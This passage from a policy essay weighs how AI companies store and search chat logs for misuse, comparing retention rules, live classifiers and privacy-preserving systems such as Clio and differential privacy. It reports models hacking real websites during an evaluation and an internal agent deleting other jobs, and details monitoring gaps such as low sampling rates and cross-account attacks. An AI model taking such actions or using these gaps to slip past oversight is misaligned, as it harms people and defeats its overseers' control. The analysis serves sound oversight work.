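| Domestic security | 19%, not statistically significant | 7%, not statistically significant |
| Infrastructure | 2%, not statistically significant | Not given |
| All English Wikipedia | 15% | Not given |

The drop for terrorism articles exceeded the drop for security articles by seven percentage points before the correction and 18 after it. Penney's simpler estimate, which subtracts the general drop in traffic, is about ten points. The results support a chilling effect but leave its size uncertain. The Signpost's *The chilling effect of surveillance on Wikipedia readers* (2017) adds that the study counted only desktop views, at a time when readers were moving to phones. That could explain some of the long decline, but it explains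 the difference between groups less well, since readers of the other articles were presumably moving to phones too.

Both studies measured reactions to famous revelations about government spying, so they can't show how people respond to a chatbot company's safety team. In Tran and colleagues' survey, 82% of users called chatbot conversations sensitive, and on average they doubted that theirs would stay private. Even so, 47% had discussed health with ChatGPT and 35% their finances. Expecting little privacy doesn't silence everyone, though the survey couldn't count people who had avoided ChatGPT altogether. Some users may speak freely because they misunderstand how chatbots handle their information. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) cites earlier research showing that most users wrongly assume that sensitive details stay within one chat. Cheon and colleagues cite evidence from clinical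 care, a closer setting than Wikipedia, that fear of forced intervention can lead patients to hide suicidal thoughts from clinicians.

Even a large chilling effect would not clearly favour live screening, because someone who fears being reported has the same reason to keep quiet whether software detects the message within a second or a week. In September 2026, police in Florida arrested a woman who had written to Claude that she would attack a sheriff's office with a gun, after Anthropic's automated monitoring flagged the messages and the company contacted the authorities. Limits on log searches will reassure users only if they know about the limits and believe that companies follow them.

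### Five rules for searches

The arguments make a stronger case for regulating searches of users' conversations than for banning them. Searches of a company's own test transcripts need lighter rules, because extra approvals would slow safety research and add little privacy.

Short retention protects people most, since nobody can steal or search a log that no longer exists. EFF wants laws that minimise the personal data companies collect, use, retain and disclose. But a company that deletes logs early may lose the evidence of slow or well-hidden misuse. A regulator could set a short default, such as seven days, and let a company keep logs longer if it can show what misuse it has caught in the extra time.

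Requiring investigators to write down their reason before each search would limit open-ended questions and changes of purpose. They would record the suspected harm, the question, and the accounts and dates that the search covers. One document could authorise a continuous automated scan for a fixed period, so that staff would not have to write the same reason thousands of times a day. Searching old logs to answer a new question would require a new document.

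A second approver from outside the investigating team would have to agree before a reviewer opens an identifiable person's log. This would make it harder for one curious or corrupt employee to snoop. If someone's life seemed to be in danger, the reviewer could look first and seek approval within a day. Anthropic's retention policy for its strongest models does not mention a second approver.

Notifying users is harder to get right, because it can warn a criminal. EFF wants companies to tell users before complying with a legal demand, so that users can contest it. Cheon and colleagues recommend telling people about a report to the police once the danger has passed. They don't make this a requirement, partly because none of the laws they examined requires it. None of the six companies they studied discloses whether it tells users afterwards. For ordinary safety searches, a company could at least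 notify people whose logs a reviewer has opened and found harmless. A few offenders who had fooled the reviewer would also be notified, but most recipients would be people like the graduate student, who could then complain if the searches continued.

Finally, outside auditors would check whether the company follows the other rules. EFF asks for regular reports on how many legal demands companies receive, and companies could publish the number of safety searches in the same way. Readers couldn't tell from those counts whether the searches were justified, so an auditor should also compare a sample of written reasons with what the investigators opened. Outside access creates its own privacy risk, because each outside reader is one more person who may see a user's words. *Grounding AI Policy* (Nicholas, 2024), published by the Center for Democracy & Technology, another digital-rights group, discusses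 giving researchers access to AI usage data. Auditors can check deletion and approvals from access records alone, and would need to read conversations only to estimate how often flags are wrong.

The audit should also cover stored scores from live classifiers. Otherwise, a company could avoid the rules by screening more broadly in real time and keeping the results.

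## The case against stricter limits on stored logs

Anthropic has made a more detailed argument for storing logs than its rivals have, because it had to defend the 30-day rule to customers with zero data retention (ZDR) contracts. The company admitted that the rule could drive customers away, but called it "essential to detect and prevent sophisticated attacks that span multiple requests", according to Axios. Companies rarely volunteer such admissions, so this one is some evidence that Anthropic believed its own argument, though much weaker evidence that the argument is right.

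Anthropic also exempted eligible Fable customers within three months, so it evidently thought it could temporarily accept the risk for some customers. Pogorelec (2026) reported in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* that the replacement system, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, reached public beta in November.

### Harm that shows only as a pattern

Anthropic's main argument has three premises and a conclusion:

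1. Some serious misuse is visible only when several requests are side by side.
2. Nobody can compare a request with earlier ones that no longer exist.
3. The harm this comparison prevents is greater than the harm that storage does.
4. Therefore companies should be free to store requests and search them for patterns.

Even OpenAI, Anthropic's main competitor, accepts the first premise. Aleah Houze, its head of product policy, described a user who asks about a weakness in a company's software and, in a later conversation, about remote access or what security tools can detect. A network administrator might ask either question. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) adds the examples of people who coordinate across accounts and agents that keep working after the user tells them to stop.

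Plenty of misuse can be detected without stored history, though. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic made 12,614 reports of child sexual abuse material after matching files against known material, and 2,018 after a classifier recognised new material. Only 193 reports were of other kinds, such as grooming or trafficking. About 99% therefore came from checks that can work on a single file. These figures cover only what Anthropic found, so they can't show how much slow grooming it missed.

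The second premise is true, but it doesn't settle who should hold the records. OpenAI says the customer can hold them while software compares them. The argument therefore justifies linking requests across time and accounts. It does not support aggregate studies of what people talk about, and it gives little support for letting staff read conversations that no software has flagged.

### What each extra day adds

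The third premise depends on how long the company keeps the logs. In its September announcement, Anthropic wrote that detection requires storing data "for a meaningful period of time", which could mean a week or a year. Critics object that companies have published little about how much each extra day of storage helps detection.

Anthropic's retention policy names the attacks that worry the company, and in July Anthropic was also directing readers to a technical white paper on the threats behind the rule. But on the public accounts, the critics are still right, because neither the policy nor the September announcement gives a count of attacks that 30 days of logs exposed and seven days would have missed. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), a security researcher's commentary, relays Anthropic's statement that it caught several attacks only by looking across many requests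 over time, but doesn't give the number of days.

How long logs are kept can determine whether software detects an attack. Suppose the software needs four telling requests to recognise an attack, and the attacker sends one every five days, starting on day 1. A seven-day log never contains more than two of them, while a 16-day log contains all four. In this case, keeping logs for 30 days instead of 16 would only give reviewers more time.

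More generally, let *D*(*w*) be the share of known attacks that software would catch with *w* days of logs. One more day is then worth

*D*(*w* + 1) − *D*(*w*).

Each extra day of stored logs puts about the same amount of additional data at risk, but probably adds less benefit once the log is long enough to expose most attacks. A company could measure this by rerunning its detector on confirmed cases using only the last seven days of logs, then the last 14 and 21. Attackers could learn something from the published results about how slowly they need to work, but they can already learn that from a published 30-day limit.

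A company that deletes logs after 30 days will seldom confirm an attack that lasted three months, so its list of known cases will consist mostly of shorter ones. The test could show that 30 days is longer than necessary, but it could hardly show that 30 days is too short unless the benefit was still rising steeply at the end of that period.

### Harms and failures that nobody foresaw

Nobody can write a live classifier for an unimagined harm. When people learn of such a harm, they need stored records to find out whether it has already happened. This is the one argument that directly supports re-scanning old logs with a new question.

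Real incidents support the case against stricter limits. Anthropic's models hacked real websites in three incidents during an evaluation that accidentally gave them internet access. The blogger thezvi (2026) complains in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the company didn't notice until events at OpenAI prompted a large-scale review of old runs. Stored transcripts made the discovery possible, but they weren't useful until someone decided to review them.

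A live classifier can also fail without anyone noticing. For eleven months, Anthropic's biological classifiers were off for contractors who rate its models' replies. The same setting stopped the company from recording flags, so it could look for misuse only in the transcripts themselves. In its previous risk report, the company had not considered these contractors' platforms as a source of risk, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

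Missing records can make incidents harder to investigate. When an agent at Anthropic deleted a large number of other computing jobs, the company believed that the agent had meant to delete only its own. As ai.rud.is points out, Anthropic can't confirm this because there was no record of what the agent did.

But this argument would also justify keeping every conversation forever, because a harm nobody imagined could have happened at any time. A 30-day log would have covered only the last month of the eleven-month outage. Anyone who defends a 30-day limit already accepts that privacy outweighs this argument at some point.

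The examples also come from tests, contractors and internal agents. They are a good reason for a company to keep its own transcripts for years, since this does little harm to privacy, but a weaker reason to keep customers' conversations, partly because the company could catch a broken classifier another way. Every day, it could send its classifiers a set of forbidden prompts written by its own staff. If the classifiers stopped responding, the company would know within a day, and a short log would be enough to check what had got through.

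### Stolen keys and mistaken bans

Defenders of log analysis also argue that it protects customers. A thief who steals a business's API key, the code that identifies its software to the AI company, looks like the business. The thief may use the key against the business's systems, employees or clients, and the theft may be detectable only from a change in behaviour over several days. ai.rud.is compares log analysis to ordinary security work, in which companies keep records of network activity because checking events one at a time misses long attacks.

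The risk of stolen keys is a good reason to offer customers monitoring but a weaker reason to impose it, since a bank with its own security team may prefer to watch its own keys. The AI company can more easily justify overriding that choice when the thief is likely to attack other people as well. It can also detect some thefts without analyzing prompts. If a key that normally handles 1,000 requests a day from Ohio suddenly handles 50,000 from another continent, the company should be able to spot the problem from account data alone.

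Logs can also help people whom the company has wrongly accused. If Anthropic bans the graduate student for asking about a nerve toxin, a reviewer who can read the whole conversation may see that it was about a pharmacology exam. Anthropic says clearing false positives is one reason it has people review flags. But the reviewer needs only the flagged conversation to clear the student, so this benefit doesn't justify storing everyone else's.

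The company also doesn't always need its own copy. Under OpenAI's planned system, business customers can investigate an alert in their own records and choose what to share in an appeal. People with personal accounts could do something similar with saved chats. The company could detect doctored copies by keeping a short code computed from the original text, since a copy with even one word changed would produce a different code.

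Needing 30 days of logs to find a pattern doesn't justify keeping flagged content for years, although Anthropic reportedly keeps some of it for up to two. Once software has found a pattern, the company needs a different reason to keep the conversation, such as a pending appeal, a criminal case or the risk that the same person will open a new account. An appeal might take two months and a criminal case several years. If a reviewer decides that the flag was a mistake, none of these reasons applies, and the company should delete the conversation on its normal schedule. Otherwise, it will accumulate alarming-looking conversations from innocent people.

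Another reason for safety teams to keep confirmed cases is to test new classifiers on them, though they could use de-identified copies for this.

### Capable models and personal accounts

Anthropic justified the 30-day rule by the abilities of its strongest models, Fable and Mythos. Yet the cyber operations in its *Threat intelligence report* (2026), which cover December 2025 to August 2026, all used its less capable Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. The company found no malicious activity of this kind on Fable or Mythos. The rule doesn't cover the models that the attackers used, and business customers can still get zero data retention (ZDR) for them.

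That looks awkward for Anthropic, but there are innocent explanations. Fable came out only in June, so it was available for less than a third of the period. Anthropic says its extra safeguards make the models much less useful for attacks. The rule is also partly a precaution, and waiting for a disaster first would defeat its purpose. Still, the cases show that pattern-based misuse isn't limited to the most capable models. If the argument from patterns works, it also applies to older models, though they could do less damage and so justify less storage.

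The case for a 30-day window also applies to personal accounts, because an attacker can sign up for one in minutes. But it doesn't support the five years for which Anthropic may keep the chats of people who allow training. Personal chats are also more likely to contain confidences about illness or marriage, which makes each day of storage riskier. Individual users also have less bargaining power than businesses. They get standard terms, whereas Anthropic consulted businesses before changing the rule for business accounts.

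### Does live screening intrude more?

Some defenders of log analysis go further and argue that live screening should have the stricter limits. Live screening examines everyone's messages, acts immediately and can refuse a lawful request. Later review can be limited to a sample, and a person can make the decision without having to rush. These defenders argue that if the more intrusive method needs tighter rules, regulators should address live classifiers first.

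This argument has some merit. A vaccine researcher may lose more from a week of refused questions than from software reading a stored log, and even a zero-data-retention (ZDR) contract doesn't exempt a customer from live screening. thezvi calls Anthropic's classifiers for biology "draconian". Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* objects that Anthropic sets the scope and sensitivity of its guardrails "without any real public governance structure".

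Later review can be light, as it is in Anthropic's monitoring of its own internal traffic. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic checks 25% of the more consequential actions by common coding agents and 0.2% of most other traffic in which models use tools. Human researchers review only about 50 runs a week.

But light sampling is bad at finding patterns. If software samples 0.2% of requests at random, the chance that it picks both of two linked requests is 0.002 × 0.002, or four in a million. The cyber incidents that led Anthropic to raise its risk rating all happened in the traffic it sampled at 0.2%. A company can sample whole accounts instead, but it will then miss most attacks spread across several accounts. It's hard for one system to both find patterns and leave most people alone, so defenders of log analysis can't easily claim both advantages.

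Later review can also lead to worse consequences than a refusal. Someone whose request is blocked usually knows it and can rephrase, complain or go elsewhere, while someone whose log leads to a ban or a police report may have had no chance to explain. Rules for live classifiers, such as published error rates and a right of appeal, would be worthwhile, but they wouldn't make log searches less intrusive.

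The better version of the argument against strict limits is that they could lead companies to refuse more requests from everyone. A company that keeps logs can answer a student's question about a toxin today and review that question if the student asks next week how to spread the toxin through a ventilation system. If the company can't keep logs, it has to decide on the first question alone, and a cautious company will refuse more often.

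Anthropic's terms don't yet show that storing logs leads to fewer refusals. Anthropic says its temporary exemption for eligible Fable customers changes only how data is stored and reviewed, and leaves its live classifiers in place. The company also hasn't promised fewer refusals to customers who accept storage. If regulators allow longer retention because they expect it to reduce refusals, they could require companies to publish refusal rates for customers with and without stored logs.

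## The case for automated analysis that company staff cannot read

A third group in this dispute wants to separate storing logs from reading them, which the other two sides usually assume go together. The customer would keep the records, or hold the only encryption keys to them, and software would still compare today's requests with last week's. The AI company would receive a short warning instead of a transcript. It could still catch attackers who spread their work over many requests, and a law firm could tell its clients that nobody outside the firm reads their papers.

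OpenAI and Anthropic announced systems of this kind for business customers within two weeks of each other, in August and September 2026. Anthropic has used a related method since at least 2024 to study trends in personal chats without researchers reading them. The business systems look for particular offenders, which is much harder to do while protecting privacy than counting topics is.

### OpenAI's Private Safety Processing

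Suppose a thief steals a bank's API key and sends two requests, several days apart, that look suspicious only when read together. OpenAI's existing classifiers check each request alone and may flag neither.

Private Safety Processing adds a second check, which needs the earlier request to be stored. OpenAI says that under a zero data retention (ZDR) contract, the content stays on infrastructure that the bank controls. It says it is also developing a version that stores the content on OpenAI's machines, encrypted with keys that the bank controls and OpenAI's staff do not have.

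Automated systems then read the related exchanges together. If they find a risk, the bank gets the full alert, while OpenAI learns the category of activity and its severity. OpenAI can use this information to decide whether to enforce its rules against the account, but its staff can't open the content even after a flag. The bank investigates using its own records and chooses what to share if it wants to appeal or help OpenAI investigate the thief. The legal exception for images of suspected child abuse still applies.

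In August, OpenAI was testing the system with early customers. They included Microsoft and the data company Databricks, according to a Bloomberg report cited in The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*. OpenAI planned to begin the rollout and publish a technical white paper in September. By early December, neither the paper nor a general launch was easy to find in public, though OpenAI could have met its date by briefing customers privately. The August post remained the main public account of how the system works, and it doesn't explain how OpenAI's software gets into a customer's storage or what it does there.

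### Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

Anthropic's system would send the bank's prompts and replies to the bank's own cloud account, under its own keys, access rules and audit logs. Pogorelec reports that neither Anthropic nor the cloud company keeps a copy after the transfer. When the software finds a suspicious pattern, it creates a "Safety Case", which the bank's security team can load into the system it already uses for other security alerts. A Safety Case contains no prompts or replies, but the team can read the transcripts in its own storage. The team then reports back to Anthropic, according to Abdullahi (2026) in *Anthropic’s Claude Misuse Beta*.

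If the bank uses Claude through Amazon Bedrock or a Google-managed service, the cloud provider runs the monitoring safeguards instead of Anthropic, and the data never leaves the provider's environment. The bank then has to trust Amazon or Google to run the software as described.

In the September announcement, Anthropic offered customer-owned storage, customer-managed keys and fully automated review as options that a business could turn on separately. A bank's use of Enterprise Frontier Safeguards therefore doesn't guarantee that Anthropic's staff have no access, so a client needs to ask which options the bank chose.

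Anthropic opened the public beta on 23 November. It covered Anthropic's own developer platform and the Amazon and Google clouds, but not yet Microsoft Foundry, which the September announcement had also promised. According to Anthropic's application page, *Enterprise Frontier Safeguards*, completing the form doesn't guarantee access. Anthropic doesn't charge for the system, but customers who use their own storage pay their cloud provider for storing, reading and writing the data.

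*Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies*, a September 2026 article from DeepLearning.AI, an education company, says customers will have to keep the data for 30 days, the same as under the June rule. But the software analyses a "rolling window", and Help Net Security noted that Anthropic had not disclosed the window's length, which matters a good deal to attackers. If the window is seven days, the other 23 days of stored data help investigators but not the detector.

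| | Private Safety Processing (OpenAI) | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (Anthropic) |
|---|---|---|
| Where content sits | Customer's infrastructure, or OpenAI's in encrypted form | Customer's cloud account, if it chooses this |
| Who holds the keys | The customer, when OpenAI stores the content | The customer, if it chooses this |
| What software reads | Related exchanges, together | A rolling window of prompts and replies |
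| What comes out | Category and severity to OpenAI; full alert to the customer | Safety Case to the customer, without prompts or replies |
| Who reviews the content | The customer | The customer, if it chooses fully automated review by Anthropic |
| How to contest a flag | Appeal to OpenAI, sharing whatever the customer selects | The customer's team reports its findings to Anthropic |
| Status in early December 2026 | Tests with early customers announced in August; no wider launch evident | Public beta for eligible customers since 23 November |

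Before Anthropic announced its system, the analyst Sanchit Vir Gogia said the two companies differed over evidence. In CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), a Chinese trade report on OpenAI's preview, Gogia said that Anthropic wanted enough content to investigate a case itself, whereas OpenAI wanted the customer to hold the case and the provider to hold the alert. Anthropic has since adopted most of OpenAI's position, and has gone further on one point by sending its flags directly to the customer.

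### Software still has to read the text

Encryption protects stored text, but ordinary software has to decrypt it before judging whether it describes a cyberattack. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* objects that promising employees can't see the data is different from promising the company's systems can't. The software can read every line, and the company that wrote it decides what it looks for. By early September, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had disclosed its exact criteria for unsafe activity or published an independent audit of its design.

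How much this matters depends on what the software is allowed to send out. A fixed format limits what an alert can reveal. If each alert must use one of 20 categories and one of five severity levels, there are only 100 possible alerts, so each carries less than seven bits of information, about as much as one typed character. That is too little to reconstruct a merger plan, whereas a free-text alert might include the name of the company being bought.

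A customer also needs a way to check that the software does only what the provider promised. Tetali proposes a set of tools for this in *Improving Safety with Privacy*, the summary of a 2026 talk. One is confidential computing, in which a processor runs a program in a sealed part of its memory that even the machine's owner can't normally inspect. Another is remote attestation, which lets the processor send a signed fingerprint of the program it is running. Tetali leads a privacy engineering team at OpenAI, but the summary doesn't mention Private Safety Processing by name.

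To combine the two, the bank, or an auditor it trusts, would examine the monitoring software and record its fingerprint. When the provider's machine requests the decryption key, the bank's key server first requires the attestation. If the fingerprint matches, the server releases the key into the sealed memory, and the software reads the logs there. If somebody at the provider has added a line that copies transcripts to another machine, the fingerprint no longer matches and the server withholds the key.

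This is much better than a line in a privacy policy, but software updates are a practical problem for the bank. The provider will want to update its detector whenever attackers change tactics, and every update has a new fingerprint. Taking two weeks to examine each update would delay the bank's response to new tactics by two weeks. If the bank approves updates automatically, the attestation proves only that the provider's latest software is running, not what that software does. Tetali lists software updates among the unsolved problems, along with appeals and incident handling. An independent laboratory that approved updates for all customers at once could shorten the delay.

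### When the customer is the wrongdoer

Alerting customers works well when the customer is the victim, such as a bank whose key was stolen. But a criminal group can also register a company, and then the "security team" that receives the alert may be the people who planned the attack.

OpenAI's design handles this better, because OpenAI gets its own signal and can act on it whatever the customer says. Anthropic's September announcement says that flags go directly to the customer, whose people "take it from there", but doesn't say whether Anthropic also receives a copy. Anthropic keeps the results of its live classifiers under zero-data-retention agreements, so it would notice blatant single requests, but those results are least useful against the slow, scattered attacks that the new system is supposed to catch.

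Vetting customers reduces the risk, and the large banks that helped design the system are unlikely to be fronts for hackers. A rogue employee at one of them is more likely, and the bank's own security team is well placed to deal with that person. But these safeguards weaken as Anthropic admits more and smaller customers. It could help for Anthropic to receive a category and severity with every alert, as OpenAI does, and to require customers to explain serious alerts within, say, three days. Anthropic should also treat missing logs as a warning, since a customer who controls the storage can delete a record or withdraw a key.

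Attacks spread across several companies' accounts are harder to detect. Anthropic justified its June rule partly by the need to compare activity across accounts. Suppose a thief steals access keys from five businesses and uses each to carry out one-fifth of an attack. The records are now stored in separate clouds under separate encryption keys, so no single customer can see the pattern. Software with access to all five sets could compare them, but each business would have to allow its confidential material into a process that also handles its competitors' data. In their announcements, the AI companies don't explain whether their systems can make this comparison.

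Moving review to the customer also changes whose privacy is at stake. An employee who asks a work chatbot about depression or joining a union may fear a manager more than a stranger at an AI company. The businesses that negotiated these systems wanted to keep the provider's staff out, which protects the business but leaves employees exposed to their employer. An employer that has to store a month of prompts for safety may find other uses for them.

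### Alerts without evidence

If OpenAI sees only the label "cyber, severe", it can't tell whether the software has flagged a hacker or a network administrator. This matters because false alerts can far outnumber true ones when attacks are rare. Neither company's announcement gives an error rate for its new system.

The customer has to investigate the alerts. Gogia said of OpenAI's system that zero retention moves the burden of investigation without removing it, and Help Net Security similarly warned security managers that they would have to staff the alert queue. If a large bank gets 100 alerts a day and each takes 20 minutes to check, that is about 33 hours of work, or more than four full-time people every day. A bank can afford that, but a ten-person software company probably can't and may start dismissing alerts unread.

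Appeals are a more awkward problem, because staff can't read the conversation in dispute. Anthropic received about 52,000 appeals against account bans in the second half of 2025 and overturned about 1,700 bans, or one for every 30 appeals. These figures cover ordinary accounts, and because Anthropic was judging its own decisions, they don't show how many of the other bans were mistakes. But its reviewers could read the conversations. Under OpenAI's design, a law firm that wants to prove its innocence may have to hand over the documents it bought zero retention to protect, and if they are privileged, it may not be free to do so. An outside reviewer with a duty of confidentiality could read them and give OpenAI only a yes or no on the appeal.

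The companies will also find it harder to learn from mistakes. Pogorelec reports that Anthropic won't use the data held under its system to train models or classifiers. This promise is sensible, but it means a false alarm about a bank's routine security test can't be added directly to the next version's training data. The customer's reports will help with false alarms, but not much with attacks the software missed, because those give the customer no alert to investigate.

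Providers could estimate how many attacks their detection software misses by planting invented ones. With a customer's permission, they could insert invented sequences of requests into its logs at random times and count how many the software finds. If it finds 40 of 50, the provider learns that the software catches about four-fifths of attacks like those, without anyone reading a real prompt. The result depends on how well the invented attacks resemble real ones, so someone would have to keep updating them.

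### Clio, a tool for studying groups

Finding trends requires less information about individuals than catching an attacker does. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes how Anthropic used a system of the same name to study a million conversations on Claude's personal plans. The system works in five stages, with privacy checks along the way.

First, Claude answers questions about each conversation, such as which task the user wants done, under instructions to leave out private information. For the graduate student's question about a nerve toxin, the answer might be "explain how a toxin affects the nervous system". Simple features, such as the number of messages, can be computed without a model.

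Second, Clio turns each answer into a list of numbers called an embedding, so that answers with similar meanings have similar numbers. The k-means algorithm then sorts the embeddings into a chosen number of groups, each centered on its own average. The student's question might be grouped with hundreds of others from pharmacology courses. Clio discards any group that has too few conversations or comes from too few accounts.

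Third, Claude looks at samples from each remaining group and writes a title and summary, again with instructions to omit private details. Another automated check then removes any group whose summary still contains such details. For this check, the researchers defined private information broadly, to include facts that could identify a village of 100 people or a business of 15.

The fourth stage arranges thousands of groups into a hierarchy, where pharmacology questions might go under science education. In the last stage, an analyst explores the result on a map. The process cost about $49 for 100,000 conversations, or one-twentieth of a cent each. No human team could read that many conversations for that price, which is one reason the method is both attractive and worrying.

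### How well Clio worked in 2024

To test Clio's accuracy, the researchers had a model generate 19,476 artificial conversations whose topics they already knew. Clio reconstructed the categories with 94% accuracy, compared with 5% for random guessing. Real conversations change topic more than artificial ones, so the 94% figure may somewhat overstate Clio's accuracy in actual use.

To test privacy, the researchers scored the text at each stage for 5,000 real conversations. The share with private information fell at each stage, and none of the final groups contained any. This is a good result, but its strength depends more on the number of groups than on the number of conversations. If the 5,000 conversations formed 100 groups, finding no private information in any of them would still be consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 3%.

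Clio also found coordinated abuse that checking conversations one at a time would have missed. Many accounts were asking Claude for search-engine keywords on the same topic, a sign of automated spam, though no single conversation broke the rules. Another large group used an identical, complicated prompt to draw Claude into sexual role-play, and a third group was reselling access to Claude. Anthropic removed the accounts in all three cases. Because Clio groups conversations by meaning, it caught some formats that a search for matching text would have missed.

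The researchers also used Clio to look for mistakes in the company's classifiers. They had Claude rate the conversations for concern from 1 to 5, then compared the average for each group with the proportion that the classifiers had flagged. The correlation was 0.71, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The disagreements showed that the classifiers had wrongly flagged people asking for help with CVs, perhaps because CVs are full of personal details, and Dungeons & Dragons players discussing monsters' combat statistics. The classifiers also often missed translations of sexually explicit text. They flagged 60% of one group of requests for an uncensored novel with extreme sex and violence.

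Those results are for classifiers from 2024, and they were measured against Claude's own ratings, so they would not reveal errors that Claude and the classifiers share. They still support the third position, because they show that a company can learn, without anyone reading the games, that its classifiers wrongly flag people who play Dungeons & Dragons.

Clio needs many similar conversations to form a group, so it will probably put one person's plans for a poisoning under a larger topic and miss them. Tamkin and colleagues say the tool is not useful for rare behaviour and can't prove that something is absent. This is a serious gap for the worst kinds of misuse, where one success may be enough to cause great harm.

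### When a group leads back to an account

The spam case also depended on a feature that the research version of Clio lacks. When Anthropic runs Clio for safety, it drops the minimum group sizes and the final check for private details, and it can link results to individual accounts. A small number of authorised staff can see these results. Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?* confirms that this is a separate version, although most of the page describes the more private research version.

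When a suspicious group appeared, designated members of the enforcement team reviewed it. They were authorised to open conversations flagged for breaking the rules, in a secure setting. The company didn't ban anyone automatically based on a group alone. But the 2024 paper gives no fixed test for what makes a group suspicious, so staff decide whether to look more closely.

Anthropic had good reasons for this, since minimum group sizes would hide a gang that used three accounts, and a ban requires knowing whom to ban. But the practice weakens the claim that automated analysis can replace reading, because in these cases software narrowed millions of conversations down to a few suspicious groups, which people then investigated. Most users' privacy is still better protected, since their conversations never reach a reader. Someone whose innocent conversation lands in the wrong group gets less privacy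 than the phrase "privacy-preserving" suggests.

### Differential privacy

Clio's protection rests on instructions to a model and on tests that found no leaks. Differential privacy offers a mathematical guarantee instead. An analysis has this property if adding or removing one person's data barely changes the probability of any result. Formally, for every pair of datasets *D* and *D′* that differ by one person, and every set of possible results *S*,

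Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ *e*^ε × Pr[*M*(*D′*) ∈ *S*].

*M* is the analysis, which includes deliberate randomness. The number ε (epsilon) sets the strength of the guarantee, and a smaller ε means more privacy.

Suppose Anthropic wants to publish how many people asked about nerve toxins last month. The true number is 40 without the graduate student and 41 with her. Anyone who knew about the other 40 could tell from an exact count whether she asked. So the company adds random noise from a bell-like curve called the Laplace distribution, with a scale of 1/ε. If ε is 0.5, the published number will be off by two people on average, with a less than 1% chance of being off by more than ten.

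Since *e*^0.5 is about 1.65, any published number is at most 1.65 times as likely with the student in the data as without her. If the observer initially thought there was a 50% chance that she had asked, seeing the count could raise that to at most 62%. With an ε of 3, the limit would be 95%, so a company that advertises differential privacy without giving its ε tells people little about how strong the protection is.

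Each additional release weakens the protection. Ten counts, each with an ε of 0.5, can add up to an ε of 5, which in the worst case would let the observer become more than 99% sure. Someone with 50 conversations also needs one guarantee that covers all 50, not a separate one for each.

Tamkin and colleagues said they did not use differential privacy in Clio because it writes detailed descriptions, and noise is much harder to add to text than to numbers. Urania, a system that Google researchers published in 2025, adds the noise before any text is written. It groups conversations with a differentially private method, then uses noisy counts to select keywords for each group. A language model writes each summary from the keywords alone, so it has no private conversation to repeat even if it ignores an instruction to protect privacy. The researchers compared Urania with a pipeline modelled on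 Clio that lacked differential privacy.

Differential privacy loses detail, because a keyword that only a few people used should be hidden by the noise. That loss is often acceptable when studying how people use AI, but it defeats the purpose of enforcement. A method that guarantees one person's data will barely affect the output can't also be used to identify that person as someone building a weapon. Differential privacy could show that a spam operation was growing across thousands of accounts, but the company would need another method to identify them.

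### Outside researchers

If nobody needs to read the conversations, a company can let outsiders ask questions about them. Anthropic piloted this in 2026 with a Stanford laboratory, an Oxford laboratory and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) describes the pilot, which used Clio under its newer name, Anthropic Insights.

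The researchers wrote questions for Claude to answer about each conversation and tested them on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. Anthropic's legal and privacy teams reviewed the final versions. Anthropic then ran the questions on about 250,000 personal Claude conversations each for Stanford and Oxford, and on about 250,000 sessions with Claude Code, its programming tool, for METR. The researchers received descriptions and counts but never saw a conversation.

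Anthropic's staff read every group description before sharing it. They removed or redacted 1.8% to 3.3% of the groups, which covered 3% to 4.3% of the conversations. They say they shared most descriptions of misuse but cut those explaining how users got around safeguards. The company gave its reasons each time and could not veto conclusions, but it had the final say on which data to release, which limits how independent a study of its own failures could be.

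Anthropic also had a team at Imperial College London test its privacy claims. The team had two weeks and $1,000 in Claude credits to try to identify users from the published groups. It identified no one, but it did link one group to a popular open-source project because the group's description repeated distinctive phrases from the software. Anthropic plans to raise the minimum number of users per group substantially.

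The test is encouraging about published summaries, but it did not cover every privacy risk. Anthropic's list of threats excluded its own internal use of the tool and the security of its servers. Anthropic also treated one kind of leak as harmless in itself. If a group of 100 conversations shows 70% with low frustration and 29% with medium, a reader can work out that one had high frustration, even though Anthropic hid that count. Differential privacy would make such subtractions inexact.

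The appendix also warns safety teams that if researchers ask Claude to find a problem in every conversation, it will find one, however small. It can label correct answers "overconfidence" and ordinary legal guidance "uncredentialed legal advice". The 2024 accuracy tests covered topics, not judgements about a model's behaviour or a user's emotions. Anthropic advises against using the groups to measure how common a harm is. A company would have to be even more careful if it used them to decide whose conversations to open.

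### People with personal accounts

The new business systems don't cover most of the people who confide in chatbots. OpenAI's system excludes personal ChatGPT plans, according to The Next Web, and Anthropic offers its system only to eligible organisations.

This design is harder to extend to personal accounts. A bank's security team can review an alert about an employee, but on a personal account the alert would go to the person under suspicion. Someone planning a poisoning might stop after receiving it, or it might lead them to switch to a different account. Most people would also struggle to manage encryption keys, and would lose their old chats if they lost the key.

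A company could still keep personal chats on its own servers and allow only sealed software to read them. If the software found a serious pattern, it would unlock the relevant exchanges for a reviewer and keep the rest of the account closed. It would sometimes unlock the graduate student's question about the toxin by mistake, but the reviewer would not see her months of other chats. Attestation would let an outside auditor check that the software had no other way to unlock a conversation. This is less protection than a bank gets, since the company's staff could read some flagged text, but it would let an outsider test the usual promise of limited staff access.

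## What live classifiers and log analysis each catch when people misuse AI

The case for searching stored logs for misuse depends largely on how much live classifiers miss. The public evidence suggests that live classifiers are now good at blocking openly dangerous requests but much weaker against people whose individual requests look ordinary. Nearly all of this evidence comes from AI companies, which decide what to test and which investigations to publish.

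### How hard the classifiers are to beat

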